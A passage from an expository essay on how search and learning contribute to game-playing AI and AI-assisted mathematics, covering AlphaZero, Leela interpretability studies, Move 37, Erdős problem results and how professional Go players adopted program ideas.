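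AlphaZero also varies its training games by choosing moves in proportion to their visits. If a move has 5% of the visits, the program plays it about one time in 20 and learns from the positions that follow. In matches it plays the most visited move.

This loop changes the training distribution. AlphaGo's policy network learned from a fixed set of human games. Its value network learned from games that began with moves from the human-trained policy, then included one random legal move, and continued with the reinforcement-learning policy. In AlphaZero, every training position comes from self-play. The first games are close to random, and later ones come from searches with an improving network. In chess, this process generated 44 million games in about nine hours.

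As AlphaZero moved on from random play, its games came to partly resemble human games. Silver and colleagues report that it discovered the common human chess openings and played them often. In shogi, it frequently played one of the two most common human openings but seldom the other. The program had no human games to copy, so good play itself must account for much of the overlap. The search helps create the network's training data, but this data includes only positions that can arise when the program plays itself. Opponents of some Go programs have exploited the resulting gaps.

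### How much of the strength comes from search?

Silver and colleagues compared versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed, giving each five seconds a move on one machine. They measured strength in Elo, a rating system in which a player rated 230 points higher than an opponent wins about 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
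| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Search with policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Search with value network and rollouts, priors from simple patterns | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |

Removing the search lowers the program's rating by 1,373 points, and replacing the policy network with simple patterns lowers it by 813. The contributions of the parts do not simply add up, because how much the search helps depends on the networks that guide it and evaluate its positions.

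Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and its network alone at 3,055. A player with a lead of 2,130 points would almost never lose, although the gap is too large to convert reliably into a winning percentage. The network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass, still came close to the 3,140 rating of a 2016 version of AlphaGo that ran its search on 176 graphics processors, though the two ratings come from different tournaments.

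In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading program that uses alpha-beta search and at the time had a hand-written evaluation function. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, although Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second, a thousand times as many as AlphaZero. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish when given only a tenth of the thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did.

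These figures show how selective the search was, but the reduction in computation was smaller than they suggest. AlphaZero does far more arithmetic per position because it has to run a large neural network. It also used four of Google's specialised chips with its 44 ordinary processor cores, while Stockfish ran on 44 cores alone.

Silver and colleagues also suggest why AlphaZero's kind of search suits a neural network. Alpha-beta search passes the best or worst value up the tree at each level, so one badly overrated position can determine the program's choice. Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations of many positions, so errors in different directions tend to cancel out. Averaging does not remove an error that affects a whole group of similar positions.

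### Chess without search

A program may need less search during play if its network has learned to predict what a search would find. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far this can go. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds each, the 15.3 billion estimates would take a single machine about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest prediction, without considering the opponent's replies.

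The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only about 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training set, so memorising positions cannot explain the result.

Against other programs on Lichess, though, the same network was rated only 2,299. People may have resigned lost positions that programs would have played out, and ratings earned against people may not be comparable to ratings earned against programs. A chess master reviewing the games found that the network made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably than people do.

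The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When it predicted nearly certain victory for several moves, it could switch between plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. They also added a rule for draws by repetition, because the network did not receive the game's earlier moves as input. The program that played at grandmaster level therefore included these two additions as well as the network.

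The same study compared networks with and without search, mainly in a tournament between programs. Ratings from that tournament are not on the same scale as ratings from games against people. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program based on AlphaZero, used 400 simulations per move when they searched.

| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved, % |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1 |
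| AlphaZero, value function only | 1,992 | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero, with search | 2,470 | 95.6 |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6 |
| Leela, value function only | 2,418 | 95.9 |
| Leela, with search | 2,858 | 99.6 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2,299 | 95.4 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | 2,711 | 99.8 |

Search with only 400 simulations added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. The transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues remained 412 points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training data, and they don't know whether a larger network would close that gap. They think the method is unlikely to produce a player much better than its teacher, whereas self-play lets each round of search improve on the last.

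These networks can play without searching because they were trained on data that search produced. The transformer learned from a searching program's estimates, and AlphaZero and Leela learned from their own kind of search. So none of them shows how strong a program would be if it were trained without search.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without an external search might still consider future moves internally, or it might rely on a large collection of patterns, such as positions in which a knight can attack two pieces. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of future moves inside Leela's policy network. They selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In these puzzles, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the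 second.

Leela's network has a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test what it stored for each one. They changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, then copied the resulting values for one square into the network's calculation for the original board. If this made the correct first move much less likely, the values for that square must have mattered. The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its values in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct move by an average factor of about 6.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, no other square had an average effect larger than a factor of about 1.7.

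They also found a part of the network that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's, using one number for each pair of squares. Setting only the number for these two squares to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of more than 4.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple model to predict the third move's destination from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

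The first two experiments show that the network uses this information to choose its move, which a successful prediction alone would not prove. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely and studied only one line of play in each. They did not test whether the network compares different lines, as a search does.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the fifth and seventh moves as well, though the seventh was faint. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Disrupting the values for the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. This suggests that the network weighs at least two continuations, but Cruz says these methods cannot distinguish planning from matching elaborate patterns.

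Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the calculations of a newer Leela network into small components that often had a recognisable meaning, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. They compared the 100 components that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. Only about 7% of the combined set appeared in both lists, so the network seems to assess different moves largely in parallel. A tree search, by contrast, can return to a promising line and spend more time on it, while a network performs the same number of steps in every position.

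In one example from Lin and colleagues, White could give checkmate at once, but the network gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. Removing a white pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate raised the mating move's probability to 91.7%. They traced the low probability to components of the network concerned with defence.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found the same kind of error on a larger scale in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They examined which move Leela's policy network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present,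 so the network contained information about the winning line but still chose another move.

Sandmann and colleagues think that the last layers favour safe moves, which is usually sensible in ordinary games but wrong in these puzzles. To test this, they changed the internal values in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered about 72% of the lost solutions, but it also made the network fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

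On the same puzzles, the search that Leela uses to create its training data gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the right move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the solutions, but the positions had probably never come up in its training games. In play, too, Leela recovered the solutions with enough search. It needed more simulations with priors from the final layer than with priors from the layer before it, because the final layer had lowered the prior of the winning move.

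## What would count as a discovery beyond the training distribution?

Leela's search found a sacrifice that its network's policy had ranked below another move, in a position that had probably never come up in training. But nobody would call the sacrifice a discovery, because the puzzle came with its solution. "Beyond the training distribution" can mean several things, and a search can achieve one without the others.

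### Four meanings of "beyond"

Almost any output that is long enough will be absent from the training data, so absence alone does not make it a discovery. There are 26<sup>100</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>141</sup>, strings of 100 letters, so a random one is almost certainly in no data set, yet it is worthless. A training set is also only a sample from a distribution that covers countless other examples, so an ordinary new sentence can be absent from the data and still be well inside the distribution.

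An output may be improbable under the model. A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a proof of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of about 2 × 10<sup>−46</sup>. But the model can write the same proof in a vast number of ways, and the relevant figure is their combined probability, which might be one in ten.

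An output is outside a model's support if the model gives it zero probability. This almost never happens, because a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero and so could in principle write any text. In practice, the outputs it is likely to produce depend on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a solution, a thousand attempts will find it about 0.1% of the time, and three million will find it about 95% of the time.

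Whether an output is new to humanity depends on what people have done, not on the model. AlphaZero learned only from its own games, so a plan that no person has played can be common in its training data and have a high prior probability. Conversely, AlphaZero rediscovered human chess openings that were new only to the program.

| Output | Absent from the data? | Improbable under the model? | New to people? |
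|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of 100 letters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan that AlphaZero plays routinely and no person has tried | No | No | Yes |
| Common chess opening, when AlphaZero began training | Yes | Yes | No |

The random string passes all three tests in the table, so a discovery must also be worth something. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, cite the standard definition of creativity, which requires a work to be both original and effective or valuable. They see the same idea in a 2024 definition of open-endedness from Tim Rocktäschel's team at Google DeepMind. Under that definition, a system is open-ended if its products keep getting harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, but easier for one who studies more of its history. A generator of random strings fails the second condition because studying its history doesn't make its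 output easier to predict.

Some theorists judge creativity by more than the product. Budd and Scarfe report that Mark Runco, who studies creativity, also requires authenticity and intent, and calls the output of AI systems "pseudo-creativity" because the systems don't find their own problems or care about solving them. Those requirements may matter for poetry, but whether a theorem is new doesn't depend on its finder's motives.

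### Two scales of novelty

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, described three levels of machine creativity at a 2023 panel at MIT. In Uzwyshyn's summary, interpolation stays within existing data, extrapolation goes beyond familiar patterns but keeps the established rules, and invention creates something with new rules. The usual example of extrapolation is AlphaGo's Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, a move that commentators at first took for a mistake.

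"Interpolation" is a loose metaphor here. Literally, it means that a new example lies between old ones, which hardly ever happens with complex data. With 1,000 examples, each described by 10,000 independent measurements, the chance that a new example from the same source falls between the lowest and highest earlier values on every measurement is (999/1,001)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about two in a billion. By that standard, nearly everything a trained network does is extrapolation, so the literal definition cannot be used to distinguish routine results from original ones.

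The line between extrapolation and invention is easier to draw. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis wrote that Move 37 was only a glimpse of what AI could do, and that true invention would mean devising a game as deep and elegant as Go. In an interview the same year, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he said that in mathematics, an inventive system would pose a problem as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. He considered this much harder than solving a difficult problem. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. Such a proof answers a question Riemann asked in 1859, so it would not meet Hassabis's standard just by being a proof, although a proof can contain ideas that do.

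Hassabis also named three things that make a problem suitable for current methods: a huge space of combinations, enough data or a simulator to learn what that space is like, and a clear objective. This suggests that inventing a game is hard because there is no verifier. A program could search through sets of rules as easily as through moves, since rules are only text, and it could learn from thousands of existing games. But nobody has a program that scores games for depth and elegance.

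Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, divided creativity into three types, which the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy discusses in *The Creativity Code*. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing set of rules, such as a new strategy in Go. Transformational creativity changes the rules to make previously impossible things possible, as when geometers dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines.

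Boden's exploratory creativity corresponds roughly to Hassabis's extrapolation, and transformational creativity to invention, but Boden's types are not ranked, because combining known ideas can be trivial or profound. For example, in May 2026 an OpenAI model used a construction from algebraic number theory to disprove Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Number theory and plane geometry are both old subjects, but Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the method novel enough for a top journal.

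In terms of search, Boden's exploratory creativity means searching a fixed space, and her transformational creativity means replacing that space with another. Whether a program can be transformationally creative depends partly on how its designers defined the space. A Go program can never propose a move that breaks the rules of Go, but a language model can write down new definitions, so a change of rules may be just another point in its search space, though a very improbable one.

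### Can search get there?

In the 2023 podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist for artificial general intelligence, whether language models needed search. Legg replied that Move 37 had not come from the human games in AlphaGo's training data. AlphaGo had identified the move as "quite unlikely, but plausible", and search had then shown that it was very good. He said language models of the time could blend things, for example by telling a Harry Potter story as a Kanye West rap, but he did not expect any system to truly step beyond its training data without powerful search.

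In Legg's description, the policy has to give the move some probability, and the search has to show that the move is better than it first looks.

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, said in an April 2025 podcast that language models are powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and that to go further, systems would have to "figure things out for themselves" by learning from experience (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). Kahn uses Move 37 as an example. Many language models are trained on the judgements of human raters, who might have marked the move down as a blunder. Self-play trains on the result of the game instead, so no person has to recognise a good move. *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) had earlier reported Silver's view that AlphaZero showed "the essence of creativity".

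AlphaZero both searches and learns from experience, so we cannot tell from it which of the two matters more. To find out, Legg and Silver would have to look at a language model that learned only from human writing and then searched with an exact verifier, because it would meet Legg's condition (search) but not Silver's (learning from experience).

A more sceptical view is that search only recovers what the model already makes likely. Much of the evidence for this view comes from pass@k experiments, but François Chollet, who created the ARC set of visual puzzles, gave a more general reason in *Francois Chollet*, a 2024 interview with Patel. He described language models as a "big interpolative memory" that stores many small solution programs. Given a problem, the model retrieves a suitable program and fills in the new values. On Chollet's account, making the model bigger adds programs but does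 not enable it to build a new one from parts when no stored program fits.

Patel objected that these models have seen so much that it is hard to tell whether a given problem is in the training distribution. If everything is in it, he asked, why does it matter that a model cannot leave it? Chollet answered that no training set can cover a world that keeps changing. He saw some use in search, and pointed out that explicit searches through possible programs were then doing better on ARC than language models. He said he would change his mind about the models if there were a critical mass of cases in which they adapted to a truly novel task. Several results on Liu's list for 2026, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, may be such cases, but each one raises Patel's question of what was in the training data.

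Part of the disagreement between Legg and the sceptics is about words. Suppose a proof needs three unusual steps, and the model gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000. Sampling whole proofs would take about a billion attempts, but if a verifier can confirm each step before the model goes on to the next, about 3,000 are enough. Legg and a sceptic can agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the search found something the model would never have written by itself or recovered three steps it already had. Their substantive dispute is over solutions with a step that the model would practically never propose, and over whether training on the results of search can make such steps likely.

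A third possibility is that a trained model searches within its own reasoning. It writes out a long chain of thought, trying one approach after another as each fails, without a separate program to keep track of a search tree. Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in a mode called Deep Think, which Hassabis describes as using "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". According to Liu, an experimental OpenAI model got the same score, 35 points out of 42, with proofs written in ordinary language. If such reasoning counts as search, Legg can be right that search is necessary, but engineers don't have to add it from outside the model, as he supposes they must.

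Liu draws a related distinction between earlier systems and those that reason in ordinary language. In the earlier systems, the learned model pruned a search through a narrow space that people had fixed in advance, and a program checked every candidate. Liu thinks this shares features with brute force. The systems that reason in ordinary language seem different in nature to Liu, who grants that the line between clever search and intelligence is debatable.

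In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman reject an assumption all these views share, that the search should aim at a goal. They argue, partly from experiments, that ambitious goals are deceptive because the stepping stones to them often look nothing like the goal. A search that scores each candidate by its closeness to the goal will therefore discard them. Budd and Scarfe give the example of YouTube, which began as a video dating site. Stanley proposes dropping the objective and searching for novelty instead.

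Sacrifices gave Samuel's checkers program the same trouble on a smaller scale. Stanley and Lehman's argument seems strongest for what Hassabis calls invention, where nobody can write down the objective. It is weaker for a stated conjecture, because an exact verifier rewards only a finished proof, whatever route the program takes to it. But if a value function guides the search, it can still score the stepping stones wrongly.

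### Testing a claimed discovery

A natural first test is an exact check that the result is correct. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) show that checking correctness can rule out most claimed results, but that many of the rest may not answer the intended question. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia's learned verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

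A formal proof checker would have rejected the 137 invalid answers, but not the 50 that correctly answered a misread or badly worded question. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one.

The next test is a search of earlier literature, which Feng and colleagues found slower and harder than checking the mathematics. Of the 13 meaningful answers, five came from published solutions that Aletheia had located, and three more turned out to be in the literature already. That left five that seemed new, two complete and three partial, down from an earlier count of nine. In one case, the answer followed immediately from a theorem that Erdős had published with a colleague before he asked the question.

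Erdős problem 397 is a good illustration. It concerns the central binomial coefficients, where *C*(*n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*, so that *C*(2) = 6 and *C*(3) = 20. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of different central binomial coefficients to be equal. Aletheia found an endless family of them, one for every whole number *k* from 3 upwards:

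*C*(*k*) · *C*(2*k* − 2) · *C*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 2) = *C*(*k* − 1) · *C*(2*k*) · *C*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 1)

For *k* = 3, this gives *C*(3) · *C*(4) · *C*(50) = *C*(2) · *C*(6) · *C*(49). The equation is easy to check by hand because *C*(*n*) is 2(2*n* − 1)/*n* times *C*(*n* − 1). So *C*(50)/*C*(49) is 99/25, and *C*(3) · *C*(4) divided by *C*(2) · *C*(6) is 1,400/5,544, or 25/99. The product of the two fractions is 1, so the two sides are equal.

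GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes formal proofs, later produced the same counterexample together. The problem then turned out to be essentially Problem 3 from the first day of a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. A commenter on an online forum had called it "too easy".

The solution to problem 397 was therefore correct but already known. It is harder to establish whether Aletheia's training data contained it. Feng and colleagues read the agent's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had looked the answer up, but they could not rule out that the underlying model had seen the test question during training. They call this possibility "subconscious plagiarism". They think it very likely happened with problem 1089, where the agent never mentions the paper containing the answer in its logs but often mentions that paper's sequel.

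Sometimes only part of a solution is new. Problem 659 asks for a set of points with few distinct distances. A 2014 blog post had essentially the same construction but had not ruled out one troublesome arrangement of four points. Grayzel, a student, published a full solution based on a response from Gemini. Reviewers credited the new part and noted that the AI might have drawn on earlier attempts. Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026) quotes Grayzel on the "fuzzy boundary" between an AI's own novelty and help from the literature.

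A literature search can refute a claim of novelty but cannot prove one. Feng and colleagues call their count of new solutions an upper bound, and think it highly plausible that people had found the remaining solutions years ago and not bothered to publish them. The case for novelty is stronger when many experts have tried a problem and we can explain why they missed the answer. heise online's *Creative solution* reports one such case from April 2026, a 60-year-old Erdős problem. The mathematician Terence Tao said that people had tended to start by moving the problem into a continuous setting, whereas the AI stayed with whole numbers and solved it with existing tools.

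Hassabis has suggested avoiding the problem of leaked answers by training a model only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Examiners could check the result against a known theory that the model could not have read. Hassabis said in 2026 that current systems would clearly fail. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because a model limited to text from before 1911 would also have far less to learn from.

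A solution can be correct and absent from the literature even if the model could have produced it without search. To check whether search contributed, researchers can estimate how likely the model is to produce the solution alone. Multiplying the token probabilities of one written solution gives a lower limit, since other wordings would also count. Sampling gives an upper limit. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Both estimates require a version of the model from before any training on the solution. If the model reasons at length before answering, the sampled attempts already include any searching it does in that reasoning.

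The last test is to compare the search with the model alone at equal compute. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra, even with an expert's guidance, did not find a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry, while a team of agents running on the same model found one in 20 hours. To attribute the difference to how the agents organise their search, one would have to give the model alone as much computation. Suppose a search succeeds after 10,000 calls to a model. If the model solves the problem unaided in 3 attempts out of 10,000, 10,000 independent attempts would find the solution 95% of the time, and the search has added little beyond repeated attempts. If its chance is 1 in 10 million per attempt, 10,000 attempts would succeed about one time in a thousand.

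## Did game programs find moves and ideas that people had not?

Players have recorded and studied Go and chess games for centuries, so new ideas are easier to identify in these games than in most fields. The best-known candidate for a new idea is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in Seoul on March 10, 2016.

### Move 37

Lee had a white stone on the fourth line from the edge, near the middle of one side of the board. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, so the opponent gains territory along the side while the attacker gains influence in the centre.

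*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints David Silver's explanation of why the move was shocking. Players learn from a young age that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line. On the fifth line, it gives the opponent an extra row of territory, and players did not think influence in the centre was worth that much.

DeepMind's staff could not explain the move at first. Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, watched from the London office, where a colleague who knew Go and the program was commenting on the game. Lanctot told Dharna and colleagues that the commentator was taken aback and said he would not expect such a move in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two guessing why AlphaGo had played it. Lee later said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative" (quoted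 by Google DeepMind).

Accounts differ on how much the move contributed to the win. Hassabis calls it decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Michael Redmond, a professional who commented on the match in English, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that he thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game and fell behind after a few slack moves. A later analysis supports the move itself. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a later and much stronger program, would have made one exchange of moves first and then played in exactly the same place.

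### What found the move?

Redmond also reported that one of the programmers had checked AlphaGo's files and found that AlphaGo gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. He said the move was "on the edge" of the search, which then promoted it to first choice, but added that he did not really understand the mechanics. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes the same figure as AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play there. The two descriptions agree if the figure is the move's prior, because the priors in the published version of AlphaGo came from a network trained to predict human moves.

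The selection formula, with AlphaGo's published exploration constant of 5, gives a rough estimate of when the search would first try Move 37. If the other moves looked no better than an untried one, the search would divide its visits in proportion to the priors and first try Move 37 after about 10,000 simulations. If the leading move's estimated value was 0.1 higher than an untried move's, it would take about 50,000.

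After a move's first few visits, its prior hardly matters. Suppose AlphaGo had run 100,000 simulations and 100 of them had gone through Move 37. The move's exploration bonus would be 5 × 0.0001 × √100,000 / 101, or about 0.0016. Move 37 needed many thousands of visits to become the most visited move, and it could have received that many only if its average value was high.

The human-trained prior therefore contributed little to finding Move 37. It nearly kept the move out of the search, and a program that played the policy's top-ranked move would not have chosen it. The evaluations and the look-ahead led the program to the move, but it is harder to tell how much each contributed. The value network may have already rated the position highly just after Move 37, in which case a program could have found the move by evaluating the position after each legal move and searching no further. Or the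 position may have looked ordinary until the search had followed it for several more moves.

Deciding between these would require the value network's estimate immediately after the move and a record of how the move's average value changed as its visits increased. Neither Redmond nor Brinkmann and colleagues give these. Even if the first estimate were high, search would still be part of the explanation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later wrote that the value network in the version that beat Lee had learned from games AlphaGo played against itself, so earlier searches had helped to train it.

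### Ideas that professionals adopted

Later programs changed how professionals play whole phases of the game, which is less likely to be a fluke than one surprising move. Go players learn joseki, standard corner sequences that they consider fair to both sides. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Silver says that over 40 days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero discovered the joseki that people played, then dropped some of them in favour of its own variations, which top players now study and use.

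A well-known example is the early corner invasion at the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from both edges. Teachers used to warn against it because the invader gets a small territory while the opponent gets a strong wall facing the centre. Redmond noted in the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo Zero strongly favoured the 3-3 points. It took territory first and reduced the opponent's large framework later, and some young professionals had adopted its opening techniques.

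Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, said after losing to a 2017 version of AlphaGo that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Gobet and Sala quote this in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* and add that AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later.

In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals partly by making huge bets, sometimes about $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Noam Brown, who led its development, told an interviewer that strong players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players (quoted by Dharna and colleagues). The bets were difficult even for experts with excellent hands, and they have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

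Go players already knew they could play at the 3-3 point, and poker players knew they could bet everything. The programs added evidence that these options were better than people believed. A teacher's rule against a move works like hard pruning, because if all strong players obey it, their games contain almost no evidence that could overturn it.

### Did professionals copy the programs or innovate?

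Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured how professional Go play changed. They examined more than 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo chose its best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's move. They scored the professional's move as 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave up three points of winning chance scored 97.

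Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. A game that first left known sequences at move 10 scored 50, and one that left them earlier scored higher.

Quality had changed little over 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. Novelty had been falling, as one would expect when the number of recorded games keeps growing, but it jumped at the same time. A regression that adjusted for differences between players and stages of the game gives the following average quality, in percentage points relative to ordinary moves before the programs appeared.

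| Type of move | Before strong programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Professionals used to lose 0.61 points on average when they left known sequences, and afterwards they lost only about 0.1. New moves improved nearly twice as much as other moves but were still slightly worse than them. They also explain little of the total improvement directly, since only one of the 60 moves that Shin and colleagues counted in each game is the "first new move". However, the measure treats every later move as ordinary, even though the players are by then in a position that may never have occurred before.

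A professional could score well on both measures by memorising a program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. When they removed these, the remaining moves still showed a similar rise in quality.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.
- Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.
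- Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if they had been played before 2016, hardly changed the rise in novelty.

These tests make it unlikely that professionals only memorised complete sequences, but they are weaker evidence against looser kinds of copying. A player who uses a corner pattern learned from a program will often create a new sequence for the whole board, because the other corners are different. A move that KataGo ranked a close second also counts as different from the program's choice, even if the player learned it from a program. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that human moves have matched those of an algorithm like AlphaGo Zero far more often since 2017, which suggests that players copied a good deal.

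Shin and colleagues could not show from the timing alone that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of decisions by elite chess players, cites better evidence from South Korea. Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while those who had no access because they were doing army service did not.

The burst of novelty may not have lasted. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* follows openings up to 2024, including 31,559 games between people from 2016 onwards. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that the disruption from AI looks modest and short-lived over four centuries of recorded play. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining when the programs arrived. In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that openings on an online platform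 became less varied as players gained experience with AI analysis. If players all learn from the same program, it can give each of them new ideas and still make their play more alike.

Professionals have changed more than their openings. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly the parts of a position depend on one another, and finds that professionals now sustain more interdependent positions than their predecessors did. In this respect, their play has moved closer to that of the programs.

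### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero also learned much that chess players already knew. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network, although its training included no human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have.

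They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal values. One of the layers they used represents each position as 16,384 numbers. The method had four stages.

1. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.
2. They ran AlphaZero's tree search and compared its preferred line of play with worse lines from the same search. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gave the internal values a higher weighted sum along the preferred line than along the worse ones. If several lists worked, they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero.
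3. They tested whether another player could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the later one on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and then took a test on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tested whether the concept was new to people, and removed a further 27.1% of those remaining.

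For the novelty test, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. From each set, they extracted the main patterns in the internal values and tried to reconstruct *v* from the first *k* patterns. The novelty score is

‖*v* − *v*<sub>human</sub>‖² − ‖*v* − *v*<sub>AlphaZero</sub>‖²

where the two subscripts mark the best reconstructions from each set. They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every *k* they tried, meaning that AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction.

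This tests whether a concept poorly fits grandmasters' games as AlphaZero's network represents them, but not whether anyone has ever had the idea. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's own play, which could bias the comparison towards its games. The two sets of games also overlapped heavily. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857, about 5% fewer.

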